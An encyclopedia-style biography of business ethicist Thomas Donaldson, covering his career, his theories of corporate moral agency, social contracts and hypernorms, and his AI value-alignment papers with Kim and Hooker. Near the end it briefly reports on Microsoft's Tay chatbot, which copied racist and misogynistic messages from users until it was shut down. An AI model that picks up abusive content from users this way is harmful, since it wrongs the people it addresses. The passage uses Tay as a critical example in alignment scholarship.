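# Thomas Donaldson: business ethicist and co-author of a proposal for AI value alignment

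## Education, university posts and honors

Thomas Donaldson (born 1945) is an American philosopher and the Mark O. Winkelman Professor Emeritus of Legal Studies and Business Ethics at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. He helped found business ethics as an academic field in the late 1970s. Most of his books and papers are about what companies owe to people other than their owners and which standards apply to a firm that trades in many countries.

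He has also written on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend or as ethics requires. Between 2018 and 2021 he wrote three papers with Tae Wan Kim and John Hooker of Carnegie Mellon University on how to hold such systems to ethical principles. In them, the three argue, as Donaldson also does in criticizing business school research, that observing what people do or approve of cannot on its own settle what they ought to do.

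### Basic concepts

Business ethics is the study of right and wrong in commercial life. Donaldson's introductory course covers advertising and sales, hiring and promotion, financial management, pollution, product safety and decisions that cross borders, according to his Wharton School faculty page, *Thomas Donaldson*. In a typical case, a company from a country that outlaws bribery wants a contract in a country where officials expect a payment. A lawyer can tell the company which statutes apply, but whether it would be right to pay is a question for business ethics. The philosopher Richard De George warns in *A History of Business Ethics* that people use the term in many ways and that its history changes with the definition. Donaldson takes the philosophical approach, arguing for moral principles and then working out what they require of a firm.

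The bribery case also illustrates the difference between descriptive and normative statements. "Most companies in this market pay bribes" is descriptive because it describes what companies do, and a survey could confirm or refute it. "Companies ought not to pay bribes" is normative because it concerns what companies ought to do, so no count of actual payments could refute it.

The is-ought gap is the principle that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone. Philosophers usually trace it to David Hume in the 18th century. Suppose nine managers in ten think a small bribe acceptable. To conclude that it really is acceptable, one needs another premise, such as "whatever most managers accept is acceptable", which is itself normative and not very plausible. Donaldson and his co-authors call the attempt to do without such a premise the "naturalistic fallacy". G. E. Moore coined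 the phrase in 1903 for a narrower mistake, defining "good" as some natural property such as pleasure, but the looser use is common. In a 2019 handbook chapter, Donaldson wrote that business researchers often commit the fallacy by drawing normative conclusions from descriptive evidence. Facts are still relevant, because once some principle makes harm count, the fact that a payment harms someone bears on whether it is wrong.

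Deontology is the family of ethical theories, associated with Immanuel Kant, that judges actions by duties and principles and not only by results. A dealer who lies about a used car's history may do no damage if the car runs well and the buyer never finds out. A deontologist can still call the lie wrong because the dealer broke a duty of honesty, or acted on a rule that would stop working if every dealer followed it.

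Value alignment means making AI systems behave in accordance with human values or with ethical principles, and the two can conflict. For example, a program that screens loan applications might learn from the past decisions of bank staff. If the staff rejected creditworthy applicants from poor districts, the program may do the same. It would then match what the staff valued in practice but violate a principle of fairness, and training it on more such decisions would not fix the problem.

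### From Kansas to Wharton

Donaldson earned both his degrees at the University of Kansas, a BS in 1967 and a PhD in 1976, and was a graduate student in De George's department. In November 1974 the university held the first conference on business ethics, which grew out of a lunch where De George and the dean of the business school lamented the business scandals of the day. In the Society for Business Ethics' *Philosophical History*, De George attributes the conference to a wider change in philosophy. He writes that John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) had weakened the dominance of meta-ethics, the study of what moral language means, and that medical ethics had given philosophers a model for working on practical problems.

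Donaldson went from Kansas to Loyola University of Chicago, where he stayed from 1976 to 1988. He rose from assistant to associate professor and in 1984 became the Henry J. Wirtenberger Professor of Ethics in the philosophy department. He and a colleague, Patricia Werhane, had to teach a business ethics course for which hardly any material existed, so they collected their own. Their anthology, *Ethical Issues in Business*, came out in 1979, the same year as two competing ones, and had reached its eighth edition by 2007. As De George remembers it, philosophers generally did not consider business ethics real philosophy at first, and business school faculty thought its practitioners were ignorant of business and probably hostile to it.

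Donaldson moved to business schools. He spent 1988–89 as the C. Stewart Sheppard Professor at the University of Virginia's Darden School, a visiting post according to the encyclopedia entry *Donaldson, Thomas*. From 1990 to 1996 he held a chair in business ethics at Georgetown University, where he was also an adjunct professor of philosophy and a senior research fellow at the Kennedy Institute of Ethics. (Wharton calls it the John Connolly chair, but other biographies spell the name Connelly.) In 1996 he joined Wharton as the Mark O. Winkelman Professor and stayed for the rest of his teaching career. *2025 Newly Retired & Emeritus Faculty Program and Reception*, a brochure from PASEF, the University of Pennsylvania's association of senior and retired faculty, lists him among the honorees for 2024–2025.

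Donaldson directed Wharton's doctoral program in Ethics and Legal Studies from 2002 to 2008. According to the Wharton School's *The Aspen Institute Announces Thomas Donaldson As Winner of 2009 Faculty Pioneer* (2009), the program began in 2003 as the first of its kind in the world, and Donaldson was instrumental in developing it. The founders of business ethics had trained as philosophers and learned about business later, but students could now earn a doctorate in the subject at a business school.

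His editorial work also spanned philosophy and management. He was an associate editor of *Academy of Management Review*, a leading journal of management theory, from 2003 to 2007, and of *Business Ethics Quarterly*, which publishes both philosophers and management scholars, from 2015 to 2020. In 2008 he chaired the Social Issues in Management Division of the Academy of Management, the professional association of management scholars. The division dates from 1976, and business schools were already teaching its subject when philosophers arrived. The philosophers had at first kept apart from it because they thought it lacked grounding in ethical theory.

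### The Society for Business Ethics

Donaldson founded the Society for Business Ethics with Michael Hoffman, director of the Center for Business Ethics at Bentley College. De George, who later became the society's historian, calls the two men its Romulus and Remus in the society's *Chronological History*. The oldest document he could find is a letter dated July 6, 1978, in which Donaldson invited him to be a founding member of an organization for "professional ethics" or "business ethics". Donaldson and Hoffman had not yet decided which. Norman Bowie and Tom Beauchamp also received invitations, which brought the number of founders to five, all of them philosophers.

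Turning the letter into a society took almost two years. In December 1978 Bowie, Donaldson and Hoffman ran a workshop in Washington during a meeting of the American Philosophical Association, and 70 people came. A rival group, the Society for Professional Ethics, then proposed a merger. Most of the steering committee preferred to stay independent, and at the end of 1979 the group settled on its present name. In January 1980 Donaldson sent letters asking for annual dues of five dollars. By April 7 the society had 185 paid members, and on April 25 it held its first meeting, a two-hour session in Detroit with two papers. Donaldson and Werhane ran much of the society's business from Loyola and for a time served jointly as treasurer.

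In 1980, members of the Society for Business Ethics elected an executive committee of De George, Donaldson and Werhane, who agreed that Donaldson would be chair for 1981. Wharton and other institutions describe him as a past president of the society, though strictly it had no such office then. The society's *Former Officers* lists elected presidents only from 1990 and lists the earlier leaders as committee chairs. De George allows that Donaldson is one of several people with some claim to have been the first president. Donaldson later served another term on the committee, until Hoffman replaced him in 1987.

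The society passed 500 members in 1983 and 1,000 in 1997. Two Europeans who had attended its meetings, Georges Enderle and Henk van Luijk, started a European network in 1987, and national societies followed in nine countries. It is harder to say how much of this is due to Donaldson. De George, who was also a founder and so is not a disinterested witness, thinks the individuals don't matter much, because several people had begun separately and others would soon have formed a society if these philosophers had not. That seems right about the field, though the people who handled the letters, the workshop and the dues still deserve credit for that work.

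### Public roles

Outside the university, Donaldson was an appointed member of the National Adjudicatory Council of FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (called NASD when he joined), from 2004 to 2009. FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms in the United States. Much like an appeals court, the council can review a hearing panel's decision to fine or suspend a broker and uphold, change or reverse it.

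He chaired the FTSE4Good US Committee from 2002 to 2018. FTSE4Good is a series of stock-market indexes that include only companies meeting set environmental, social and governance standards. Outside experts advise the index provider on those standards. His longest post of this kind was as a trustee of the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, from 1992 to 2018. The Council is a New York nonprofit that holds public discussions and publishes work on the ethics of international relations. Its archive includes an October 2000 article on workers' rights in which he argued that voluntary corporate codes of conduct and legal regulation are both necessary. It also includes a panel he took part in in April 2009, after the financial crash, on restoring trust in the global financial system.

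In 2002 Donaldson testified before the US Senate on the Sarbanes-Oxley legislation, which tightened corporate accounting rules after the Enron scandal. In 2006 he addressed Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, on the organization's reform plans. His recent consulting clients include KPMG, Goldman Sachs and Ernst & Young. Wharton Executive Education's *Thomas Donaldson* lists many more organizations where he consulted or lectured, including Walt Disney, Pfizer and the World Bank.

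### Honors

In 2009 the Aspen Institute, a policy organization, gave Donaldson its Faculty Pioneer award for lifetime achievement. The program honors business school teachers who bring ethical, environmental and social issues into the MBA curriculum, and it received more than 125 nominations that year. Institute staff chose the finalists in consultation with academics, but the final judges came from companies, including Microsoft, Shell and FedEx, so the award is better evidence of his standing with business than with other scholars.

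In 2016 the Social Issues in Management Division gave Donaldson the Sumner Marcus Award, which honors one member each year for service and scholarship, according to NDWorks' *Business ethics professor honored for career achievement*. It had already given him its outstanding book award twice, in 1998 for *Ethics in International Business* (1989) and in 2005 for *Ties That Bind* (1999), which he wrote with his Wharton colleague Thomas Dunfee. The years between publication and award suggest that the division was rewarding influence more than novelty.

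The Society for Business Ethics gave Donaldson its award for "Lifetime Achievement for Distinguished Service" in 2019. The society's *About the Awards* also lists him as the 2013 winner for scholarship, which most short biographies omit. Only five people won both awards between 2009 and 2019: De George, Werhane, John Boatright, Joanne Ciulla and Donaldson. Also in 2019, interviewers recorded him for an oral history archive at the University of Illinois. *Business Ethics Pioneers*, from the Center for Professional Responsibility in Business and Society, describes the archive as holding conversations with more than fifty founders of the field.

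His teaching awards date from 1991, at Georgetown, to 2019, at Wharton. In 1998 and 2005, he won the Wharton prize for the highest student ratings of any MBA instructor.

In October 2014 a small group of business ethicists from several countries gathered at Wharton in Donaldson's honor. A blog post from that weekend, *the future of business ethics research* (2014), describes him as one of the field's pioneers and "certainly most influential voices". In 2015 he became an associate editor of *Business Ethics Quarterly*, and the journal devoted a special issue to his work, titled "Normative Business Ethics in a Global Economy: New Directions on Donaldsonian Themes". Ten scholars contributed to the issue, among them the philosopher Manuel Velasquez and the management theorist Andreas Georg Scherer. Donaldson replied in a 2017 commentary arranged under four themes: the corporation as a moral agent,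 the idea of a social contract for business, the management of ethics inside companies, and the place of values in business.

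## His main works on business ethics

### Corporations as moral agents

Donaldson's first book, *Corporations and Morality* (1982), is about whether a company can have moral duties. People often blame a company, and not only its managers, for selling a dangerous product. That makes sense only if a company can act well or badly. But a company has no body or feelings, and hardly anyone would give it all the rights of a human being.

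Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation is a moral person because its hierarchy and procedures turn individuals' decisions into the company's own intentions. John Ladd, by contrast, thought that a formal organization can act only on its set goals, so reproaching it for immorality is like reproaching a machine. Donaldson disagreed with both. Against French, he pointed out that a cat stalking a mouse has an intention, yet no one considers it a moral agent. He added that if companies were moral persons, they should also be able to vote and draw Social Security. Against Ladd, he argued that companies can, and sometimes do, make decisions on moral grounds.

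Donaldson therefore separated moral agency from moral personhood. An agent can have duties and deserve blame, while a person also has the rights of human beings. He set two conditions for a company to be a moral agent. It must be able to use moral reasons in making decisions, and its decision-making must control its policies and rules as well as its outward acts. A drug company would meet both conditions if it withdrew a medicine because the drug may harm patients, and then scrapped the bonus scheme that had encouraged staff to hide bad test results. A company that could withdraw the medicine but could not change the scheme would not be a moral agent.

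In *Denying Corporate Rights and Punishing Corporate Wrongs* (2015), Sepinwall argues that it is hard to hold that companies have moral duties but no rights. On one account, rights protect choices. A moral agent must be able to choose, so a company that qualifies for blame also qualifies for rights. On the rival account, rights protect interests, which companies seem to have. If a company's interests don't count for its own sake because it isn't conscious, Sepinwall argues, then its lack of consciousness also rules out moral agency.

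Donaldson's two conditions do not mention consciousness, so he could reject that last step. The argument from choice is harder for him to answer. He could grant companies a few rights, but he would then need a principle for deciding which ones. His 2019 article "Androids and Corporations" derives a company's rights from its purpose. Sepinwall would prefer to settle questions of corporate rights and punishment without first deciding what kind of being a company is.

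Manuel Velasquez attacked the other half of Donaldson's position in a 1983 article, where he denied that companies are responsible for anything they do. He argued that an act belongs to whoever carries it out with their own body and intentions, and that only human beings do that. He also feared that people who regard companies as moral beings will start to sacrifice their own interests to them. The main disagreement between Velasquez and Donaldson is whether making decisions through other people is enough to count as acting, as Donaldson's conditions assume.

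### An imagined contract with society

To work out which duties companies have, Donaldson adapted a method that Thomas Hobbes and John Locke had used to justify government. They had imagined people without a government and worked out what those people would agree to. Donaldson imagined a society in which everyone works alone, a "state of individual production", and considered the terms on which its members would allow companies to exist.

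As consumers, they would want the cheaper and steadier supply of goods that comes from specialization and expensive machinery. As workers, they would want higher incomes and less personal liability. They would also insist that companies limit the harms they tend to cause, such as pollution, the misuse of political power and monotonous work that workers cannot control. Since consumers may gain at workers' expense, Donaldson added a minimum standard of justice. Companies must not deceive people or systematically worsen any group's position, and they must respect their workers as human beings.

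John Kultgen objected in 1986 that nobody ever made this contract. Donaldson replied that he meant it to be fictional. A real agreement would show only what people had settled for, whereas he wanted to find out what would justify having companies at all. Paul Hodapp objected in 1990 that the supposed contract is really an account of what companies are useful for, which gives no independent basis for judging them. Hodapp's criticism is the better one, because if the people in the story accept companies for their benefits, the benefits seem to justify the companies and the agreement adds little. The criticism applies less easily to the minimum of justice, which protects people even when harming them would leave society richer overall. Hsieh (2016), in *The Social Contract Model of Corporate Purpose and Responsibility*, collects these exchanges and concludes that Donaldson's account of what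 companies are for is still worth pursuing, but that much of the benefit would come from giving the contract a different role in it.

### Rights and duties across borders

A contract with "society" gives limited guidance to a company that operates in many societies. In *The Ethics of International Business* (1989), which Wharton lists as *Ethics in International Business*, Donaldson looked for standards that hold in all of them. He counted a right as fundamental if it protects something very important, faces substantial and recurrent threats, and imposes burdens that are fair and affordable. He listed ten such rights: freedom of physical movement, ownership of property, freedom from torture, a fair trial, nondiscriminatory treatment, physical security, freedom of speech and association, minimal education, political participation, and subsistence.

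Following the philosopher Henry Shue, Donaldson distinguished three duties: to avoid depriving people of a right, to help protect them from being deprived of it, and to aid those who have already lost it. Companies must avoid depriving people of any of the ten rights on his list, and must also help to protect the last six. A factory that employs eight-year-olds full time, for example, fails to protect their education, even though it has not closed any school. Donaldson did not require companies to aid the deprived, because he thought that was mainly the job of governments. He later made exceptions, arguing in a 2023 article that a company such as Pfizer or Moderna may have to make its COVID-19 vaccine more accessible in developing countries, even at the expense of long-run profit, because health is the purpose of its industry.

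Donaldson offered managers an "ethical algorithm" for the many practices that the ten rights do not cover. It applies when the host country accepts a practice that the company's home country considers wrong.

1. The manager finds out why the host country accepts the practice, and in particular whether the reason is its lower level of economic development.
2. If so, the company may adopt the practice only if people in the home country would accept it at a similar level of development.
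3. If the reason has nothing to do with development, the company may adopt the practice only if it cannot do business successfully in the country otherwise and the practice does not clearly violate a fundamental international right.

A poor country may allow more air pollution than a rich one because it needs the jobs more. An American manager would then consider whether Americans would accept that much pollution if they were as poor. Hiring employees' relatives ahead of better candidates is a different case, because a country may favor it out of respect for family ties and would still do so if it grew rich. A company must not follow this custom if it can do business without it. Racial segregation at work is impermissible even if business requires it, because it violates the right to nondiscriminatory treatment. Even when a practice is permissible, the company may have a duty to speak out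 against it.

The algorithm's weak point is its test for poorer countries. Nobody can observe what Americans would accept if they were much poorer, and the manager who has to guess usually has a financial interest in the answer. The test also makes the home country's opinion decisive. People in desperate conditions put up with a great deal, and their accepting something does not make it right. The list of fundamental rights has to limit the harm this can cause, and Donaldson did not think the algorithm could replace other moral reasoning.

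### Whose interests count

Stakeholder theory is about the people to whom managers are responsible. A stakeholder is anyone with a legitimate interest in what a company does, including employees, customers, suppliers and neighbors as well as shareholders. R. Edward Freeman popularized the idea in a 1984 book, and about a dozen more books and over 100 articles on it had appeared by 1995. That year, Donaldson and Lee Preston, a management scholar at the University of Maryland, argued in *Academy of Management Review* that writers on stakeholder theory were defending different claims under the same name.

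The descriptive version of the theory is that companies are arrangements of many interests, and that managers treat them as such. The instrumental version is that companies that look after their stakeholders do better on conventional measures such as profit. The normative version is that stakeholders' interests have intrinsic value, so managers ought to consider them whether or not it pays. Because of the is-ought gap, evidence about managers or profits could not by itself establish the normative version.

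Donaldson and Preston treated the normative version as fundamental partly because the other two could not justify the theory. They cited an old survey in which about four in five senior managers thought it unethical to serve shareholders alone. They noted that if such beliefs justified the theory, a new survey with the opposite result would refute it, and hardly any of its supporters would accept that. The evidence on profits was also weak, and even strong evidence would have supported caring for employees only while it was profitable.

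Donaldson and Preston based their positive argument on property rights, the usual basis for the view that managers should serve shareholders alone. Property rights are limited, since owners may not use what they own to harm others. They also need a justification, and the usual ones appeal to people's needs, efforts and agreements. These apply to other stakeholders too. For example, an employee of thirty years has put effort into the company, and its neighbors need clean water. Donaldson and Preston concluded that the principles supporting shareholders' claims also support those of other stakeholders, and that the shareholder-only view is "morally untenable".

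Freeman became the most interesting critic of the article's three-way division. In *Creating Ties That Bind*, Freeman and Harris (2009) argue that the word "stakeholder" both describes and evaluates, because calling a group a stakeholder already grants that it has a stake. They are right about the word, but they also accept that one can focus on either aspect for some purposes, which is all Donaldson and Preston need. For example, one can ask whether fair wages raise profits separately from whether a company owes its workers fair wages regardless.

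The article did not bring the order its authors had hoped for. Egels-Zandén and Sandberg, in *Distinctions in Descriptive and Instrumental Stakeholder Theory* (2010), find that most scholars refer to the same basic distinctions but use the theory in fundamentally different ways. According to Phillips, Barney and colleagues, in *Stakeholder Theory*, no attempt to define the theory's limits has won universal acceptance. The article also gives managers little guidance on what to do when stakeholders' claims conflict. Donaldson seems to have agreed. In *Integrative Social Contracts Theory*, published the same year as the article, Donaldson and Dunfee (1995) complained that business ethics still had no normative theory adequate for detailed problems such as hostile takeovers or plant relocations, and they did not think stakeholder theory could fill the gap.

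### Integrative social contracts theory

Dunfee, a legal scholar, had approached the subject through the rules that business people really follow, writing in 1991 of "extant social contracts". Mayer explains in *Community, Business Ethics, and Global Capitalism* (2001) that Dunfee thought a business, a working group inside it or a consortium of firms could be a community with its own moral norms. Donaldson had worked from an imagined contract. The two men combined these approaches in a 1994 article and then in *Ties That Bind* (1999). *Precis for Ties that Bind* (Donaldson and Dunfee, 2000) describes the result as a set of often unspoken understandings within industries, companies and economic systems, all subject to a deeper, universal contract.

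Donaldson and Dunfee's universal contract is hypothetical. Its parties are rational people who know their own moral convictions but not which economic community they belong to or how rich they are. (John Rawls had used a similar device, but his parties do not know their moral convictions.) They realize that moral reasoning has limits in business, because nobody can take in all the relevant facts, general theories do not settle every case, and people have built their economies differently. So they would agree to leave each community some "moral free space" in which to make its own rules. But they would require that members consent to the rules and be free to object or leave, that no rule violate a hypernorm, and that conflicts between communities be settled by rules of priority.

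The contracts inside communities are real, so finding them takes observation. A norm is "authentic" in a community if most members approve of following it, most disapprove of breaking it, and well over half follow it when it applies. Common behavior alone does not make a norm authentic, since most drivers in a city may speed without thinking that speeding is right.

Hypernorms are universal principles, which Donaldson and Dunfee call "norms by which all others are to be judged". In *Can Hypernorms Be Justified?*, Scherer (2015) describes three kinds. Procedural hypernorms protect the rights to speak up and to leave, without which consent would mean little. Structural ones support the institutions a society needs, such as property and fair treatment under the law. Substantive ones concern what is right and good in itself, such as respect for human dignity. Donaldson and Dunfee thought the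 procedural and structural kinds were implicit in the universal contract, but the substantive kind came from outside it.

To help managers recognize a hypernorm, Donaldson and Dunfee listed eleven types of evidence, including support from major religions and philosophies, global business organizations, prominent nongovernmental organizations and the laws of many countries. Under their test, a manager should presume that a principle is a hypernorm if two or more types of evidence support it, unless similar evidence counts against it or supports an incompatible principle, or applying it would violate a widely recognized human right.

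The rules of priority apply when two communities have conflicting norms and neither violates a hypernorm. As long as outsiders aren't significantly harmed, a community's own norms govern dealings that stay inside it, and any method it already has for settling conflicts of norms applies. Otherwise, the rules give more weight to the norms of larger communities, norms that the economic system depends on, norms that agree with several others, and norms that are precise rather than vague. Donaldson and Dunfee meant these as rules of thumb, so a manager still has to judge how much each one matters.

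### A payment at the port

Suppose an American company has a container of spare parts in a foreign port, and a customs officer wants $300 to release it. Other importers pay. The manager first has to decide whose norm applies. The officer's colleagues are one community, and they may well approve of such payments. The host country is another, and its citizens suffer when the customs service works only for those who pay. Because the payment affects people outside the customs office, the officers' norm cannot settle the matter.

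Next, the manager finds out whether the host country's people accept the practice. The fact that importers pay doesn't settle this, because people can comply with a practice they reject. If the law forbids the payments, most citizens resent them, and officers take the money in private, then the norm is not authentic and creates no obligation. Donaldson and Dunfee made a similar point about bribery in general, arguing that an official who takes a bribe usually breaks a duty to the government and the public, and that this duty is itself one of the country's norms.

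The next step is to test bribery against hypernorms. There is strong evidence of a hypernorm against large bribes, since nearly every country outlaws them, the OECD has had a convention against bribing foreign officials since 1997, and Transparency International exists to fight corruption. Donaldson and Dunfee also argued that bribery undermines political participation. When Lockheed paid Japan's prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, in the 1970s to help sell its aircraft, the money displaced the interests of the citizens he was supposed to represent. Bribery also wastes resources, because contracts go to whoever pays rather than whoever does the best work.

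A $300 payment for a routine service is a less clear case. The US law against foreign bribery makes an exception for payments that speed up routine government action, so the evidence from national laws is mixed. If no hypernorm forbids the payment and local people really accept it, the host country's norm may still conflict with a stricter norm in the company's home country or industry. The priority rules would probably favor refusing, because trade depends on honest customs. The 1989 algorithm might have allowed the same manager to pay if the company could not otherwise do business there and the payment violated no fundamental right. The later theory is stricter here because a custom must have the community's real support before it counts.

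In this example, surveys and observation show whether a community accepts a norm, and a hypernorm determines whether that acceptance can make the norm binding. Scherer quotes the two men's hope of putting "the 'is' and the 'ought' in symbiotic harmony". Facts and principles are less clearly separated in the search for hypernorms, because almost everything on the list of evidence is also a fact about what people and organizations support.

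### Criticism of hypernorms

Most critics have focused on that list. Scherer considers it ad hoc and asks why it has eleven types of evidence rather than ten or twelve. Donaldson and Dunfee gave no method for weighing the types against each other when they conflict, such as when industry standards and religious teaching disagree. They called the process "relatively easy and noncontroversial", but Scherer finds much personal judgment in their own examples. They put international standards of nondiscrimination above Saudi Arabia's ban on women driving (lifted in 2018). But although religions, philosophies and laws widely support truth-telling, Donaldson and Dunfee did not apply it as a hypernorm to market researchers who conceal that a company has hired them. Dunfee partly conceded the point in 2006, writing that some people applying the theory had had "nontrivial difficulties in identifying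 hypernorms".

Scherer's deeper objection is that agreement on a standard may not justify it. International standards often come out of struggles between unequal parties, and the agreement of powerful organizations may show only that they are powerful. Donaldson and Dunfee answered that convergence is a clue to a hypernorm but does not fully validate it. They remained "agnostic" about whether hypernorms ultimately rest on reason or on history, and thought that managers could identify them without settling the issue. That is reasonable up to a point, since people knew that torture was wrong long before philosophers agreed on why. But Donaldson and Dunfee gave no reason to think that convergence is a reliable clue in disputed cases.

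Freeman and Harris argue that hypernorms face a dilemma. If they are firm principles that override everything else, they bring back the abstract "view from nowhere" that Donaldson and Dunfee wanted to avoid. If they are minimal principles that almost everyone shares, such as not harming innocents, they are too vague to decide much. In their example, a hypernorm against child labor would seem to condemn both a sweatshop and a family farm where the children also go to school. Freeman and Harris would compare such cases and revise the principle as well as the practice, a method that Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

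Donaldson and Dunfee's theory contains a partial reply to its critics. They deliberately kept hypernorms few and general so that communities could fill in the detail, and they regarded purely procedural accounts of morality as "too thin" to protect anyone. This helps little with child labor, where people disagree about what the general principle covers. Donaldson later moved closer to his critics on method, and his 2019 handbook chapter recommends reflective equilibrium for problems in business ethics.

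Another objection is that if the substantive hypernorms come from outside the contract, the imagined agreement does not explain why they bind anyone. Van Oosterhout, Heugens and Kaptein, in *The Internal Morality of Contracting* (2006), call the theory arguably the most promising in business ethics, but note that critics often fault it for failing to produce norms that guide action. They try to derive such norms only from what contracting itself presupposes. Donaldson and Dunfee had already decided against relying on the contract alone, because they thought a fair procedure could not supply all the values needed to judge its results. They accepted a less unified theory to get firmer limits.

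Scherer's remedy is discourse ethics, an approach associated with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which a norm is valid if everyone it affects could agree to it in free and equal discussion. Scholz, de los Reyes and Smith (2019), in *The Enduring Potential of Justified Hypernorms*, use this approach to revise Donaldson and Dunfee's theory. In their version, a company would subscribe to a set of hypernorms that had passed such a discussion and treat them as absolute limits. Within those limits, it would work out local norms by talking to its stakeholders. This gives hypernorms the justification that Donaldson and Dunfee left open, but it also makes them harder to identify, because no real discussion includes everyone on equal terms and a manager may have to decide before a discussion is finished.

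## How he came to write about artificial intelligence

Donaldson came to AI through a problem in research methods. Since the 1990s he had argued that business scholars wrongly draw conclusions about what companies should do from findings about what companies do. When engineers began to train machines on human behavior, he and two colleagues thought some of the engineers were making the same mistake.

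### Facts and norms in management research

In 1994 Donaldson took up a question from the management scholars Linda Treviño and Gary Weaver, who had compared the methods of natural science with those of moral philosophy and asked whether anyone could integrate the two. Donaldson (1994), in *When Integration Fails*, described the suspicion between scientists and philosophers. Scientists think of reality as something to discover with better and better techniques. Philosophers tend to find much of this work trivial, and they notice normative assumptions in empirical theories that supporters consider purely descriptive. That same year, he and Dunfee published their theory of social contracts, which uses both kinds of inquiry for different purposes.

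In *The Epistemic Fault Line in Corporate Governance*, Donaldson (2012) applied the distinction to theories about how owners and directors should control a company. He formulated what he called an impossibility theorem to show that current theories neglect normative concepts. In *Androids and Corporations*, Donaldson (2019) cites that article when discussing Oliver Williamson's transaction cost economics, which explains companies as a way to avoid the costs of dealing in markets. Williamson's theory is supposed to be descriptive, but readers commonly take it as guidance. If a certain kind of board lowers a company's costs, we can conclude that the company ought to have such a board only by assuming that boards ought to aim at low costs, and that assumption needs a defense. The 2021 paper on AI cites both the 1994 and 2012 articles.

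Donaldson took the argument further with Tae Wan Kim in "Rethinking Right", which the *Journal of Business Ethics* published in 2018. They thought management researchers avoid objective right and wrong because values seem personal and might bring religion or moralizing into research. Kim and Donaldson recommended a limited objectivity, in which researchers look for moral reasons that hold for anyone. They considered agreement among rational, informed people a useful sign of such reasons, but not the same as objectivity. The distinction matters for AI because a machine that learns from human opinion learns at best what people agree on.

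### Intrinsic value

The idea of value in the AI papers comes from an article Donaldson wrote with James Walsh, a management scholar at the University of Michigan. *Toward a Theory of Business* (Donaldson and Walsh, 2015) begins with a question they had put to students and colleagues: if law is for justice and medicine is for health, what is business for? Few had a ready answer. Donaldson and Walsh proposed "collective value", the combined benefits to everyone whom business affects, provided that it treats each of them with a minimum of dignity. They needed an account of value to say what counts as a benefit.

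They define a positive value as a reason for acting where the person sees the object as worth pursuing. For example, a woman may want more land because it would make her feel secure, but have no further reason for wanting security, because it seems worth having for its own sake. Land is then a derivative value for her, and security is an intrinsic one because its worth doesn't depend on whether it helps her achieve other positive values. An intrinsic value is also a reason that anyone can understand, whereas wanting a car may be a matter of taste.

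Donaldson and Walsh hold that intrinsic values are objective, so slavery would be wrong even if a whole society came to agree that it was right. But they regard the wide agreement across cultures on health, dignity and justice as a clue that these values are not arbitrary. They give no definitive list of intrinsic values, and leave open whether all of them can be reduced to one, such as happiness.

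A theory of business may not need to say what to do when two values conflict, but an engineer needs to know what a machine should do in that case. Donaldson and Walsh doubted that anyone could measure different values on a single scale, so they relied on practical wisdom. In their example, a man named Bob sensibly prefers a job that pays $10 a month less to one where people treat him with contempt. Such judgment is hard to write down as a rule, and the rules in the AI papers came from elsewhere.

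### Tae Wan Kim and John Hooker

Kim was in Wharton's doctoral program by 2007, while Donaldson was still directing it. In 2009, as a student, he published an article with Katherina Glac on how Donaldson and Dunfee's theory combines the normative and the empirical. He received his PhD in 2012, according to Coursalytics' *Tae Wan Kim*, then joined Carnegie Mellon's Tepper School of Business, where he became an associate professor of business ethics. According to the Society for Business Ethics' *Introducing Tae Wan Kim, New Member of the Board of Directors* (2021), he is the only person to have won the *Business Ethics Quarterly* prize for best article twice, and his main interests are cross-cultural business ethics, especially Confucian ethics, and the ethics of AI.

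John Hooker, also at Carnegie Mellon, has worked on ethics and the mathematics of decision-making. In 2012 he and H. P. Williams published a model that combines the total benefit of a decision with fairness to the worst off. Other researchers later adapted the model to kidney exchange, which matches donors with patients.

The logic in the AI papers comes from Hooker and Kim. Their 2018 paper, *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, starts from a criticism of Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher. The Andersons had built GenEth, a program that learns ethical principles from cases that ethicists have judged. In one case, a patient refuses a medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable, and the machine has to decide whether to notify an overseer. The Andersons score each option on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Notifying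 gets (0, 1, −2) and not notifying gets (0, −1, 2). Ethicists say the machine should not notify anyone, and the program works out a general principle from enough such verdicts.

Hooker and Kim objected that these scores let a large enough benefit outweigh anyone's autonomy. If a company's false testimony sent an innocent manager to prison and benefited 10,000 shareholders by one point each, the system would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 to condemn the company. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough. But the wrong to the manager surely does not depend on the number of shareholders.

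Their alternative starts from the idea that people act for reasons, so an action has the form "if these reasons apply, do this". Instructions to a machine often have the same form. Hooker and Kim argued that one can test such a rule by checking whether its reasons are consistent, for example by considering whether they would still apply if everyone acted on them. They wrote the tests in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, which they adapted to express what someone can rationally believe. In their account, the moral agent is the programmer, who must decide which rules it is ethical to put into the machine.

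### Mimetic and anchored alignment

Later that year, Donaldson joined Kim and Hooker in writing *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They complained that researchers on value alignment had studied alignment but neglected value. They began with the philosopher Daniel Singer's version of the is-ought gap, which holds that no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a "relevantly normative" conclusion.

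The word "relevantly" deals with a technical problem. From "few people tell the truth", logic permits the conclusion "either not everyone tells the truth or deception is ethical". The inference is valid and its conclusion contains an ethical term, but the premise gives no support to the ethical half. The three authors therefore add a condition about grounding. If a conclusion *c* is normative (N*c*) and the premises *p* fully ground it (G*c*), then at least one of the premises is normative (N*p*):

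(N*c* ∧ G*c*) → N*p*

They distinguish two kinds of alignment. In mimetic alignment, a machine imitates what people do, prefer or say about values. In anchored alignment, designers tie its behavior to intrinsic values such as honesty or health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, whereas an anchored one would be honest except in familiar cases, such as when a gunman is looking for your spouse. Hybrid alignment is anchored alignment that also uses imitation.

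Kim and colleagues' example of pure imitation is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from the people who wrote to it. Some of them sent racist and misogynistic messages, Tay began to reply in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. Kim and colleagues say the case shows the danger of committing the naturalistic fallacy. It does show the danger of imitation, but a fallacy is a mistake in an argument, and Microsoft had not argued that whatever Twitter users wrote was ethical.

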